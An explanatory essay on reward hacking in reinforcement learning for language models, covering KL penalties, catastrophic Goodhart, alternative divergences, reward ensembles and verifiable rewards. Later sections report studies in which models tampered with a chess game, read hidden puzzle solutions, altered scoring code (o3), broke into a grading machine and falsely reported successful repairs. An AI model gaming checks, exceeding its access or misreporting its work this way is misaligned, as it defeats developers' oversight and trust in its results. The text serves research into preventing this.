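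The penalty had two likely weaknesses here. Clicking on a recipe and closing a menu are ordinary actions for a human player, so the trick probably didn't take the agent far from the imitation policy. The direction of the divergence may also have mattered. In RLHF, the formula averages over what the trained policy does. Baker, Akkaya and colleagues write it with the pretrained policy first, which in standard notation means an average over what the pretrained policy would do:

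$$L = \rho\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_{\text{pretrained}} \,\|\, \pi)$$

Here $\rho$ is the penalty coefficient. The order makes a large difference when an action becomes much more or much less common:

| Change in an action's probability | Cost in the RLHF order | Cost in the VPT order |
|---|---|---|
| From 50% to 0.1% | 0.69 nats | 2.76 nats |
| From 0.1% to 50% | 2.76 nats | 0.69 nats |

The order of the two distributions in VPT's KL penalty is well suited to preserving old skills, because the penalty is large when the model stops taking an action that is common in human play. For the same reason, it does less to discourage a new trick.

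### Recipes that keep or drop the penalty

The KL penalty is still standard in 2026 for RLHF with a learned reward model, according to *Deep Reinforcement Learning*. Developers are divided on whether to use it for reasoning models, which they train with verifiable rewards to work through long problems.

DAPO, a training recipe that ByteDance and Tsinghua University published in 2025, dropped the KL penalty. Its developers argue that RLHF is meant to adjust a model's behaviour without moving it far from where it started, whereas a model learning to write long chains of reasoning has to change a great deal. In its 2025 report on the Magistral models, Mistral argues against the penalty on practical grounds, because the policy moved far from the reference anyway and keeping a second copy of the model to measure the distance wasn't worth the compute.

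*Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, also from 2025, connects the decision to the type of reward. Unlike a reward model, a rule that compares an answer with the known solution stays reliable when the policy moves away from the reference, so the paper removes the penalty, which also saves memory. This follows from the explanation of the penalty as a guard, but removing the penalty is safe only to the extent that the automatic check is correct on unusual answers.

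Other developers kept the penalty when training on verifiable rewards. DeepSeek-R1, the 2025 model that popularized this kind of training, used one, as did ProRL, an Nvidia recipe from the same year. ProRL's developers used it for reasons closer to those behind AlphaStar and VPT. They started from a model that could already reason well, and found that the penalty kept training stable and preserved variety in the answers. The penalty gradually came to dominate the training signal, so they periodically replaced the reference policy with a recent copy of the trained one. Each replacement resets the measured distance to zero, so the penalty slows the policy's drift from the original model but doesn't limit how far it can eventually go.

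DeepSeek's December 2025 report on its V3.2 model treats the strength of the KL penalty as a setting to adjust for each subject. In some subjects, including mathematics, a weak penalty or none gave better results.

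## Where the KL penalty fails and what has been proposed instead

A strong enough KL penalty kept the earlier 5-point exploit rare, but a reward model with no upper limit might score another answer 5,000 points too high. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) proved that if such extreme errors are common enough, a policy can gain unlimited proxy reward with almost no KL penalty and without improving its answers.

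### Unlimited reward at almost no cost

Kwa and colleagues treat the proxy reward $U$ as the sum of an answer's true quality $V$ and the reward model's error $X$. Their results depend on how often the reference policy's answers get extreme scores. A distribution is light-tailed, like the normal distribution, if the probability of exceeding $t$ shrinks at least exponentially fast as $t$ grows, and heavy-tailed if that probability shrinks more slowly than any exponential.

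Suppose the chance of a score above $t$ is $1/t^2$, which is heavy-tailed. Take all the answers that score above some threshold $t$, and raise their total probability from $q = 1/t^2$ to $p = c/t$, keeping their proportions to one another. Each of them scores more than $t$, so together they add at least about $c$ to the average reward. The cost is

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}} = p \ln\frac{p}{q} + (1-p)\ln\frac{1-p}{1-q}$$

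With $c = 10$ and $t = 10{,}000$, the chance of exceeding the threshold rises from one in 100 million to one in a thousand. The first term is $0.001 \times \ln 100{,}000$, or 0.0115, and the second is −0.0010, so the policy gains at least about 10 points for roughly 0.01 nats. A higher threshold makes the same gain cheaper:

| Threshold | Original chance of exceeding it | New chance | KL cost in nats |
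|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 10 | 0.60 |
| 1,000 | 1 in a million | 1 in 100 | 0.082 |
| 10,000 | 1 in 100 million | 1 in 1,000 | 0.0105 |
| 1,000,000 | 1 in a trillion | 1 in 100,000 | 0.00015 |

The same argument works for larger gains. With $c = 1{,}000$, the policy gains at least about 1,000 points, and a high enough threshold again makes the KL divergence negligible. By contrast, if the reward is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, a gain of 10 points requires a KL divergence of at least 50 nats, and a divergence of 0.01 nats allows a gain of at most 0.14 points.

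If true quality is light-tailed, a small change in the policy barely affects it. In the third row, the policy gives its usual answers 999 times in a thousand, so users would notice almost no difference even as the measured reward rose sharply. Kwa and colleagues call this catastrophic Goodhart. The theorem describes a model that is no better than it was before training, rather than one that produces gibberish, as the name might suggest.

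The theorem proves that such policies exist but doesn't show that training would find them. In the third row, the reference policy gives a suitable answer only once in 100 million tries, so training may never encounter one. Kwa and colleagues accept that the outcome depends on how training proceeds, and think the reward and the KL divergence would more likely grow together. They are more worried about developers who hold the divergence at a fixed target, as Ziegler and colleagues sometimes did. Once the average reward is large, a policy trained this way can increase it more by making its rare exploits more extreme than by improving its ordinary answers.

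### Light tails and independent errors

Kwa and colleagues also proved that weakening the penalty improves the best policy's answers without limit if the error in the reward is light-tailed and independent of true quality, and true quality has no upper limit.

For example, let $V$ and $X$ both be normal with a standard deviation of 1. Under a KL penalty of strength $\beta$, the best policy raises the average of each by $1/\beta$. With $\beta = 1$, the proxy reward rises by 2 and true quality by 1. With $\beta = 0.1$, the gains are 20 and 10. This is the regressional effect described earlier.

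To find out which theorem applies in practice, Kwa and colleagues tested two open reward models, one based on Pythia 1.4B and the larger Starling 7B-alpha. They scored 30,000 sequences of random tokens with each model, then used Starling to score 16,000 texts written by the chat model Llama 7B-chat. The Pythia model's scores for random tokens and Starling's scores for the written texts looked roughly normally distributed, but the distribution of Starling's scores for random tokens was ambiguous.

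Samples of this size can't reveal events with a probability of one in 100 million, so they also ran a search algorithm that alters a text token by token to raise its score. The best text it found scored 2.24, against an average of 0.33, and Llama would write it with a probability of about $e^{-1340}$. A policy that used this text for 1% of its answers would gain about 0.02 points at a KL divergence of 13.35 nats, which is far worse than gaining 10 points at 0.01 nats. The search covered a tiny part of the more than $10^{2000}$ possible sequences, so it can't rule out heavy tails.

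If errors are light-tailed, the fall in gold reward that Gao and colleagues saw needs another explanation. Kwa and colleagues suspect that the errors weren't independent of true quality. They give an example in which the proxy is right on average at every level of quality. True quality is normally distributed with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Answers within one standard deviation of the mean have normally distributed errors with a variance of 4, and all others have none. The highest scores then go mostly to middling answers with large positive errors. Kwa and colleagues state that the average quality of these answers tends to 0 as selection gets stricter. The correct limit is 1, but their point stands because quality still stops improving.

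They conclude that the KL penalty can't be the only reason RLHF works, since it guarantees good results only under an independence assumption that real reward models probably violate. They don't identify the other reasons, though early stopping may be one.

More recent evidence weakens the case that the tails are light. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, trained a policy to attack an 8-billion-parameter reward model. With a KL penalty, the policy found token sequences with such high scores that the upper tail became heavier than normal. But the theorem concerns the reference policy's answers, and these scores came from a policy trained to find extreme scores. The reward model also received the response's raw token numbers without the prompt, unlike in ordinary RLHF.

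### Bounds and constraints on the reward

A reward of +1 for a win and −1 for a loss is immune to catastrophic Goodhart because it is bounded. Turning one loss in a thousand into a win raises a policy's average reward by only 0.002, and no policy within 0.01 nats of the reference can raise the average by more than about 0.14. The bound does not make the reward correct, and agents can still exploit it, as the StarCraft agents did when they handed their battles to the built-in AI.

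Developers can put a similar limit on a reward model's scores. Kwa and colleagues say that this prevents catastrophic Goodhart if it applies to the score of each answer. Limiting only the average score doesn't help. Beyond a certain point, a higher average would add almost nothing to the policy's reward, so the policy would do better to reduce its KL penalty. It can keep a high average with the smallest penalty by giving a few answers with extremely high scores and otherwise behaving like the reference policy.

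Even when scores are bounded, the KL penalty must be strong enough to limit exploits. If scores range from 0 to 1 and the penalty coefficient $\beta$ is 0.1, the optimal policy can increase the odds of one answer over another by a factor of at most $e^{10}$, or about 22,000, relative to the reference policy. An exploit with a reference probability of one in a million then has a probability of at most about 2%. With $\beta = 0.05$, the maximum factor is about 485 million, and the policy can produce the exploit almost every time.

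Limiting the reward can also remove information that the designer needs. Kwa and colleagues give the example of a stock-trading agent, for which a few huge gains and losses matter most. Training on clipped profits doesn't teach the agent to prepare for them. Clipping caused a milder version of this problem in *Bowling*.

Another option is to maximize the reward subject to explicit constraints. *Correlated Proxies* objects that this only moves the difficulty from designing a reward to designing the constraints. A length limit, for instance, stops a chat model from padding its answers but not from flattering users. Constraints are therefore most useful against failures that developers already know about.

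### A penalty that grows with the probability ratio

Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2024), in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, argue that the logarithm in the KL penalty makes it too lenient, and propose the chi-squared divergence:

$$D_{\chi^2}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) = \frac{1}{2}\sum_y \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\left(\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)} - 1\right)^2$$

If no probability reaches zero, the best policy under this penalty satisfies

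$$\frac{\pi^*(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)} = 1 + \frac{r(y) - \bar r}{\beta}$$

where $\bar r$ is the reference policy's average reward. The reward now adds to the ratio instead of appearing in an exponent. With $\beta = 0.2$, the 5-point exploit from earlier takes over almost completely under a KL penalty. Under the chi-squared penalty, it becomes only 26 times more likely, or 26 in a million.

The same arithmetic applies to unexpected moves that are good. In the earlier example, $\beta$ would have to fall to about 0.00004 for Move 37 to become the most likely choice, compared with 0.02 under a KL penalty.

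Huang and colleagues have a reason for choosing this divergence beyond its strictness. It measures how far one can trust a reward model that was fitted to the reference policy's answers. If $\hat r$ is the reward model's score and $r$ is the correct one, the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\,|\hat r - r| \;\le\; \sqrt{\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\!\left[\frac{\pi}{\pi_{\text{ref}}}\right]}\;\sqrt{\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}(\hat r - r)^2}$$

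The last factor is the typical error on the reference policy's answers, and the factor before it equals $\sqrt{1 + 2D_{\chi^2}}$. Suppose the typical error is 0.1. If the policy's answers are on average 4 times more likely than under the reference policy, its average error is at most 0.2. If the policy always gives an answer that the reference policy gives one time in a million, its average error could be 100, although its KL divergence is only 13.8 nats.

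Huang and colleagues built this penalty into DPO with a one-line change that replaces the logarithm of the probability ratio, $\ln z$, with $z + \ln z$. They proved that with enough comparisons, the resulting policy does nearly as well as any policy whose answers the data cover well. The proof assumes that people's choices follow the Bradley-Terry formula, so the guarantee doesn't protect against misconceptions that labelers share. The amount of data needed also grows exponentially with the range of the rewards, and they know of no way to find the best $\beta$ from the data.

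Chi-squared penalties also prevent the exploit shown in the table of thresholds. Each row has a chi-squared divergence of about 50, so raising the threshold no longer reduces the penalty for the same gain. Zhang and colleagues proved a general limit on reward gains for a related family of penalties, the Rényi divergences. The order-2 Rényi divergence is a logarithmic version of chi-squared. Their limit covers some heavy tails, but not ones as heavy as $1/t^2$.

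They tested these penalties on a 1.5-billion-parameter policy, raising the proxy's scores to the sixth, eighth or tenth power while keeping the sign, to create heavy tails. The gold reward rose and then collapsed under the KL penalty, but rose and levelled off under Rényi penalties of orders 2 to 10. The same difference appeared in their attack on the 8-billion-parameter reward model.

These results fit the theory, but the comparison favours the Rényi penalties. Zhang and colleagues set the coefficient to 1 for every penalty, and for the same pair of policies a Rényi divergence of order 2 or more is never smaller than the KL divergence. The KL penalty was therefore weaker, and a higher coefficient might have prevented some of the collapse.

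### Penalizing the states an agent reaches

In a long episode, an agent can stay close to the reference policy at every step and still reach very different states. *Correlated Proxies* describes a policy that controls insulin for a simulated diabetes patient. The proxy reward puts too much weight on the cost of insulin, so the policy gives slightly less each time. No single dose looks unusual, but the patient's glucose leaves the healthy range.

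The proposed remedy is to penalize changes in the occupancy measure, which is the distribution of states and actions that a policy visits. Let $r$ be the correlation between the proxy and the true reward under the base policy, and measure each reward's gain over that policy in standard deviations. The true gain is then at least

$$\frac{1}{r}\left(\text{proxy gain} - \sqrt{(1-r^2)\,\chi^2}\right)$$

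where $\chi^2$ is the chi-squared divergence between the two occupancy measures, without the factor of one half. With $r = 0.8$ and a proxy gain of 2, a divergence of 4 guarantees a true gain of $(2 - 1.2)/0.8 = 1$. A divergence of 25 gives a lower bound of −1.25, so the true reward may have fallen. Developers rarely know $r$, and a program can't compute the divergence directly. *Correlated Proxies* estimates it with a second network trained to tell the two policies' behaviour apart.

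The tests covered four simulated environments and a language model. One simulation is a small grid where a robot waters tomatoes but can also stand in a sprinkler that makes every tomato look watered. These are the median true rewards over five runs, where higher is better:

| Environment | Base policy | No penalty | KL on actions | Chi-squared on states and actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.33 | −1.15 |
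| Pandemic | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −11.17 |
| Glucose (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −47.6 |
| Tomatoes | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.33 | 9.17 |
| Language model | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.81 | 16.94 |

The glucose result is the strongest. The ordinary KL penalty left the patient slightly worse off than the base policy did, while the occupancy penalty came close to the −43.4 of a policy trained on the true reward. In every environment, though, *Correlated Proxies* used the true reward to pick the best coefficient for each penalty, and a developer who had the true reward would train on it directly.

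For the language model, the chi-squared penalty's lead of 0.13 was smaller than the standard deviation of 0.27 across the KL runs, so the two penalties were about equally good. Penalizing occupancy instead of actions makes no difference for this model, because each episode is a single answer, which an action penalty already covers. The choice may matter more for language models that use tools over many steps, which are more like the glucose controller.

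### Ensembles of reward models

*Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) argues for correcting the reward instead of limiting how far the policy can optimize a faulty one.

One proposal is to train several reward models and distrust answers on which they disagree. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, trained five on the same comparisons, changing only the random starting values and the order of the data. They combined the scores by taking the mean, the lowest score, or the mean minus a constant $\lambda$ times the variance.

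Suppose four models give an answer 2 points and the fifth mistakenly gives it 10, while all five give a second answer 2.5. The first answer has the higher mean, 3.6 to 2.5, but the lower minimum, 2 to 2.5. Its variance is 10.24, so with $\lambda = 0.5$ the third rule scores it −1.52, also below the second answer's 2.5. Either cautious rule therefore stops the policy from exploiting the fifth model's mistake.

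Coste and colleagues repeated Gao and colleagues' experiment with open models, and in some runs reversed a quarter of the labels to imitate human disagreement. When they chose the best of up to 12,500 answers, neither cautious rule led to overoptimization, and the final gold reward was up to about 75% higher than with a single reward model. With PPO, the ensembles reduced overoptimization, and adding a KL penalty of $\beta = 0.01$ eliminated it. Eliminating it with a single reward model took $\beta = 0.2$, which noticeably lowered the final gold reward.

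Ensembles can't detect an error that all their members share. According to *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ono, Ackermann and colleagues, 2026), Eisenstein and colleagues found in 2024 that policies still exploited misleading features when every reward model agreed on them. Reward models are likely to agree in this way when they are trained on the same comparisons. If the labelers preferred long answers, all the models will probably score long answers higher.

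Ono and colleagues also compared ensembles with other methods, including their own, which reduces or reverses the influence of answers whose ranking would flip if the reward model changed slightly. These are the percentages of answers that the gold model preferred to a reference answer:

| Task and policy | Before reinforcement learning | One reward model | Ensemble of three | Ono and colleagues' method |
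|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries, Pythia 1B | 15.7 | 21.0 | 6.1 | 60.0 |
| Summaries, Qwen2.5 1.5B | 27.3 | 66.9 | 59.6 | 66.0 |
| Summaries, Pythia 2.8B | 25.2 | 63.6 | 38.1 | 72.0 |
| Summaries, Qwen2.5 3B | 35.6 | 89.9 | 81.8 | 91.2 |
| Instructions, Qwen2.5 1.5B | 37.8 | 26.9 | 38.3 | 48.6 |
| Instructions, Qwen2.5 3B | 47.9 | 42.3 | 46.9 | 50.8 |

The ensemble did worse than a single reward model on all four summarization tests. It did better on both instruction tests, which use the same benchmark as Coste and colleagues' work, but there it only kept the policy about as good as it was before reinforcement learning. The earlier gains therefore don't carry over reliably to a new task.

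The ensemble had some disadvantages in this comparison. Ono and colleagues used three smaller reward models to keep the total size fixed, whereas Coste and colleagues used five full-size ones. Larger reward models didn't help in the worst case, the 1-billion-parameter Pythia policy. The ensemble results for the larger policies and for both instruction tests come from single runs, and Ono and colleagues were testing a rival method. According to *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (2026), ensemble methods help in practice, but developers have little principled guidance on which one to choose.

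The proposed alternatives have not made the KL penalty unnecessary. When Ono and colleagues lowered $\beta$ to 0.001 in the summarization task, the gold reward collapsed under both their method and ordinary training. At 0.005 and 0.01, their method did better than ordinary training with the same penalty. At 0.01, it also finished above the highest gold reward that ordinary training reached at any point, so stopping ordinary training early couldn't have matched it.

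Developers can also keep the KL penalty and move the reference policy. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) compares periodic resets of the reference policy, like those in ProRL, with a penalty that weakens on a schedule. In theory, both lead to the same best policy if each round of training runs to completion. In practice, the resets did best, followed by the weakening penalty and then a fixed one. The paper's explanation is that each reset keeps the policy near the good answers it found in the previous round, while a weaker penalty only lets it move further from the original model.

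## Whether automatically checked rewards give language models what games had

Developers who use penalties, bounds or ensembles keep a faulty reward model and try to limit the harm it does. They can instead drop the reward model and have a program compute the reward, as in chess, a method called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). Karpathy's argument implies that language models will stop exploiting their reward once it is exact, and RLVR is a way to test this.

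### Replacing the reward model with a program

*DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes how the Chinese company DeepSeek trained R1-Zero, a first version of the R1 model that made the method popular. For a maths problem, the model had to put its final answer in a box, and a program compared it with the known answer. For a coding problem, software compiled the model's program and ran it on prepared test cases. The model earned a second, equally weighted reward for separating its reasoning from its answer in the required format, but neither reward assessed the reasoning itself.

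During training, R1-Zero's accuracy on the 2024 AIME, an American maths competition for school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. A gain like this doesn't prove that the check was accurate. *Sailing by the Stars* (2025), a survey of reward methods, mentions a finding that random and even incorrect rewards can substitute for correct ones when training some models, such as Qwen2.5-Math.

DeepSeek avoided neural reward models in reasoning training because it had found them susceptible to reward hacking in large-scale reinforcement learning. Retraining them also takes a lot of computing power and complicates the process, which rules out the remedy that worked for the Atari agents, continually updating the reward model. DeepSeek still needed reward models to make the final R1 helpful and harmless, but it used them only in the last 400 of the 1,700 steps in the second stage of reinforcement learning,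 because more steps could lead to reward hacking. It trusted its automatic checks much more. A month earlier, the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) had called rule-based checks "resistant to manipulation or exploitation".

The training algorithm, GRPO, compares each answer with other answers to the same question. R1-Zero wrote 16 answers per question, and an answer with reward $r_i$ received the advantage

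$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_{16})}{\text{std}(r_1, \dots, r_{16})}$$

which sets how strongly training reinforces it. Leaving the format reward aside, suppose a pass earns 1 and a failure earns 0. If eight of the 16 answers pass, each of them has an advantage of 1. If only one passes, the mean is 0.0625, the standard deviation is 0.242, and the advantage is 3.87. A lone pass on a hard question therefore gets the strongest push, even if the answer passed by mistake.

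### A unit test and a win in Go

Automatically checked rewards for language models have only some of the properties that protected a win in Go from exploitation. In Go, the designer wanted nothing but a win, the rules were exact, the set of possible moves was closed, and the reward had an upper limit.

DeepSeek wanted readable output as well as correct answers, but R1-Zero's output was hard to read and sometimes mixed English and Chinese in one chain of reasoning. For R1, it added a reward for the share of words in the target language, although this slightly lowered the model's performance. Programmers also want code that their colleagues can read and maintain, which unit tests don't measure.

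Checks are also less exact than the rules of Go. Comparing a model's final answer with a known one reliably shows whether the answer is right, but it also rewards lucky guesses. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so a blind guess succeeds about once in a thousand tries, while on a yes-or-no question it succeeds half the time. Unit tests are less exact still because they cover only a sample of inputs. If a function meant to recognize prime numbers is tested only on 3, 4, 7, 8, 11 and 12, a program that just checks whether a number is odd passes all six tests, even though it would wrongly classify 9 as prime.

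This happens with real software too. The SWE-bench benchmark tests whether models can fix bugs in open-source projects. *Incident-Arena* (Fu, Drabla and colleagues, 2026) cites a study by Wang, Pradel and Liu in which 7.8% of all patches were counted as correct even though they failed the developers' own test suite.

A language model's possible actions depend on the tools its developers give it. A model that can only submit a written answer cannot alter the answer key. A coding agent runs commands on a computer, and if that computer also holds the tests, the agent may be able to read or change them, which is a kind of move AlphaGo never had. Language models also start with knowledge of how software works, which may be one reason Dharna and colleagues think models trained on internet data can "supercharge" older kinds of failure.

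The upper limit on reward is the only property of games that automatically checked rewards fully keep. A pass earns 1 however the model got it, and with 16 answers per question, the advantage in GRPO can't exceed 3.87. This rules out catastrophic Goodhart, in which a few extreme scores dominate the average. A maths problem with a known answer comes fairly close to Go if the model can only write text. If a coding agent can access its own tests, only the upper limit remains.

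### False passes on hard tasks

A check that is right about most programs can still be wrong about most of the programs it accepts. Suppose that every correct program passes the tests, and so do 2% of the wrong ones. The harder the task, the fewer correct programs there are to outnumber the false passes:

| Correct attempts | Correct programs in 100,000 attempts | Wrong programs that pass | Share of passing programs that are wrong |
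|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50,000 | 1,000 | 2% |
| 10% | 10,000 | 1,800 | 15% |
| 1% | 1,000 | 1,980 | 66% |
| 0.1% | 100 | 1,998 | 95% |

On the task with a 1% success rate, each attempt has a 2% chance of producing a wrong program that passes. If the model makes 100 attempts and the developer keeps the first program that passes, there is a 95% chance that at least one program passes, and when one does, the program kept is wrong two times in three. The developer therefore ends up with a wrong program 63% of the time.

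Reinforcement learning also selects passing programs, but by changing the policy. For example, a model might be able to write only three programs for this task: a correct one with probability 1%, a wrong one that passes with probability 2%, and a wrong one that fails with probability 97%. Under a KL penalty, the best policy keeps the two passing programs in their original proportion, because they earn the same reward. As the penalty weakens, the pass rate approaches 100% and the share of correct programs approaches 33%. A developer who relies on the tests would still overestimate the model, but training never makes it worse.

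Without the penalty, small training steps lead somewhere else, because the model reinforces a program more often if it writes that program more often. Let $c$ be the probability of the correct program, $f$ that of the false pass, and $J = c + f$ the pass rate. In the simplest form of policy-gradient training, where each program has its own adjustable score,

$$\frac{d}{dt} \ln\frac{f}{c} = (f - c)(1 - J)$$

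Whichever passing program starts out more common pulls further ahead, and the correct one eventually becomes rarer:

| Pass rate | Correct program | Wrong program that passes |
|---|---|---|
| 3% | 1.0% | 2.0% |
| 39% | 6.5% | 32% |
| 63% | 7.4% | 56% |
| 94% | 4.3% | 90% |
| 99.8% | 1.0% | 98.8% |

Gao and colleagues measured the same rise and fall with reward models, but here a reward of 0 or 1 produces it. If the correct program had started at 2% and the false pass at 1%, training would have eliminated the false pass instead. So a flawed check can ruin training on hard tasks even if it does no lasting harm on easy ones.

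*Verifier Errors in RLVR* (Moya, Thornley and Lin, 2026) works out the general conditions under which reward rises while correctness falls. It also shows that the information available during such training is generally not enough to detect the accepted errors. For example, a developer who saw only the first column of the table would see steady improvement. The paper proposes auditing some answers for real correctness and adding a correction based on the audits. This makes accepted errors rarer and correct answers more common, provided that the correction outweighs the effect of the faulty reward.

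A real model writes many different programs with the same parameters, so what it learns on one task affects the others. *Wrong the Same Way* (2026) describes a disagreement over whether RLVR tolerates false passes, with any hacking coming from the model that training started with, or whether training amplifies the hacking. The paper points out that what happens in practice depends partly on the shared parameters and on the KL penalty, which is weak or missing in many recipes. Presumably training spreads a trick that works on many tasks but not an accident peculiar to one.

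A check that accepts wrong answers seems to do more damage than one that rejects right answers. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (2026) built tasks with an exact reward, which covered both the decision and the reason for it, and then trained models on degraded versions of the check. Across four of these versions, the loss of true reward rose 2.3 times as steeply with false acceptances as with false rejections. This makes sense because a policy can learn to produce answers that the check wrongly accepts, but it gains nothing from answers that the check wrongly rejects.

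### Chess and puzzles with access to files

The closest comparison with AlphaZero also involves trying to win at chess. In *Demonstrating Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models*, Bondarenko, Volk and colleagues (2025) told language models to beat a chess engine and gave them access to the computer running the game. Some models tampered with the game instead of outplaying the engine. Reasoning models such as DeepSeek-R1 often did so by default, whereas GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which are ordinary chat models, did so only after being told that normal play wouldn't work.

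The designers of AlphaZero and the people who set this task both asked for a win at chess. AlphaZero could only make legal moves, so any win it recorded was real, but the language models could change the record, which made a recorded win only a proxy for a real one. The language models also had little chance of beating a strong engine legitimately. That puts them below the bottom row of the table of false passes, where almost any recorded win would be false.

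Roth, Samanta and colleagues (2026), in *Hack-Verifiable Environments*, did something similar with 21 text games, including Wordle, Sudoku and Battleship. They gave each model a small file system alongside the game and planted opportunities to cheat in it. Because they had planted the opportunities themselves, a program could record with certainty when a model used one, with no need for a human or a language model to judge its behaviour. They tested 12 models, which played each game in five runs of three rounds. These are the shares of runs in which a model took the opportunity at least once:

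| Planted opportunity | Average of 12 models | Lowest and highest model |
|---|---|---|
| Reading a hidden solution | 12.7% | 0% and 56.3% |
| Exploiting a bug in the game's code | 34.8% | 8% and 50% |
| Reading the opponent's instructions | 17.5% | 0% and 60% |
| Writing to the opponent's instructions | 3.8% | 0% and 31.4% |

The average rate across all four types was 17.2%. A model's rate on one type was a poor predictor of its rate on the others. GPT-5.4, for example, had the lowest overall rate at 8.5% and never opened a hidden solution, but it exploited a bug in 28% of runs.

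In a separate experiment with five models, Roth and colleagues made three of the puzzles harder, for example by allowing fewer guesses in Wordle. Most models cheated more often as the difficulty rose. Explicit instructions not to hack reduced the rate for all five models but didn't bring it to zero. In runs of ten Wordle games with a continuous memory, a model that had cheated once almost always cheated again.

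Some of these runs may not be cheating. The instructions in the main test told models to follow the rules of the game but didn't mention the other files, and opening the hidden solution counted as a hack whether or not the model used it. Roth and colleagues acknowledge that a model might open a file out of curiosity. They argue that many of the hacks were deliberate, citing the repetition and written reasoning in which models recognized the rules before breaking them.

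### Coding tasks, including impossible ones

METR, an organization that evaluates the abilities of AI models, tested OpenAI's reasoning model o3 on software and AI research tasks (*Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking*, 2025). In some runs, o3 looked up an answer that the scoring software had already computed, and in others it changed the scoring software so that any solution would get full marks.

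| Tasks | Runs with reward hacking | All runs | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench: speeding up a training script | 21 | 21 | 100% |
| RE-Bench: building a system for programming contests | 12 | 28 | 43% |
| RE-Bench: optimizing a low-level program | 6 | 24 | 25% |
| RE-Bench: other tasks | None found | 55 | – |
| HCAST, a broader set of software tasks | 8 | 1,087 | 0.7% |

An overall rate for o3 would mean little, because all the RE-Bench cases came from three tasks. METR found none in the other tasks, but that result is less certain because it checked only their runs with suspiciously high scores, while it read every run of the three tasks where it had found hacking. Many HCAST tasks are scored only as pass or fail, so a high score doesn't stand out. There, METR had another model flag suspicious runs and then reviewed them by hand. It thinks it may have missed a significant number of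 cases.

Asking o3 not to cheat made little difference. On the script task, METR ran each prompt 20 times and counted plans to reward hack in 80% of runs with the original instructions, 80% after adding "Please do not cheat" and 95% after asking for methods that the designer likely intended. With so few runs, these differences could be due to chance. When METR asked o3 ten times whether one of its hacks was what the user had intended, it answered "no" every time. METR knows of only one similar case among the people who attempted its tasks for money, though people had simpler ways to cheat, such as starting the clock late.

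Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) built the benchmark *ImpossibleBench* by taking coding problems from existing collections and changing the tests so that no solution could satisfy both the tests and the task description. A model can pass only by violating the description, so the pass rate measures how often it exploits the tests.

Developers sometimes create such tasks by accident. In July 2026, OpenAI agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face during a cybersecurity evaluation, and many of the agents that looked for ways to cheat had tasks that were unintentionally impossible. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, a report for METR, concluded that the agents seemed to have attacked mainly to learn how the evaluation's scorer worked, rather than to steal the answers.

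### What better checks can do

Someone who thinks that an exact reward is enough can reply that these were bad checks in leaky environments, and that developers can fix both. Better tests do help, but they have to improve as fast as the tasks get harder. Suppose they cut the share of wrong programs that pass from 2% to 0.02%. On the task with a 1% success rate, the share of passing programs that are wrong then falls from 66% to 2%. But if the model moves on to tasks that it solves once in 10,000 tries, that share rises back to 67%.

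METR's results are consistent with the reply. Reward hacking was 43 times as common in RE-Bench as in HCAST, and METR suggests this may be because models could see the whole scoring function in RE-Bench. RE-Bench's tasks were also harder and used different supporting software, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of hiding the scorer. A small replication, *Reproducing METR's RE-Bench reward hacking results*, found reward hacking by o3 in all ten runs of one task. Clearer instructions didn't help, but an added instruction about the situation reduced it to three runs in ten. The researcher had noticed signs that o3 knew it was being evaluated, so the lower rate may not carry over to other settings.

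Incident-Arena shows how much a second check can catch. Fu and colleagues gave ten models 20 tasks repairing live software systems, for 3,000 attempts in all. The first check measures whether the service runs normally under continued traffic. The second restarts the service or triggers the fault again, and confirms that the agent stayed within its permissions and left protected data intact. Of the 2,129 attempts that passed the first check, 990 (47%) failed the second because the repairs were unsafe or temporary.

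Most of these 990 attempts were probably poor repairs rather than attempts to fool anyone. But if a developer rewarded only passing the first check, training would reinforce a repair that disappears at the next restart as strongly as one that lasts, whatever the intent behind it.

Fu and colleagues also had adversarial agents attack every task before finalizing the benchmark. In an earlier version, Claude Opus 5 broke into the machine that graded its work instead of completing the task, after the developers had left out required submission criteria. For the final version, four language models judged the same 2,272 attempts for reward hacking. Depending on the judge, 0.0% to 3.2% of attempts contained a clear exploit, which is low compared with the 10.2% of runs with a bypassed check that Fu and colleagues cite from *SWE-Marathon*, another coding benchmark. But the judges found anywhere from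 15.0% to 68.3% of attempts at least suspicious, so even a careful benchmark can't yet reliably measure how often the milder cases occur.

Fu and colleagues also tested the checks on an impossible task, in which a hidden process restored the fault about once a second. Agents reported a successful repair in 11 of 17 runs, and the checks rejected all 11 reports. Each agent had seen a test succeed before the fault returned, so the researchers attributed the false reports to overconfidence.

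Developers can look for such weaknesses before training starts. *Before the Model Learns the Bug* (2026) recommends comparing strict and lenient versions of the same check, and fuzzing, which means feeding a check many odd inputs to see which it wrongly accepts. Sealing the environment is harder. After the attack on Hugging Face, Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reported that researchers didn't expect better security controls alone to prevent similar incidents as agents become more capable.

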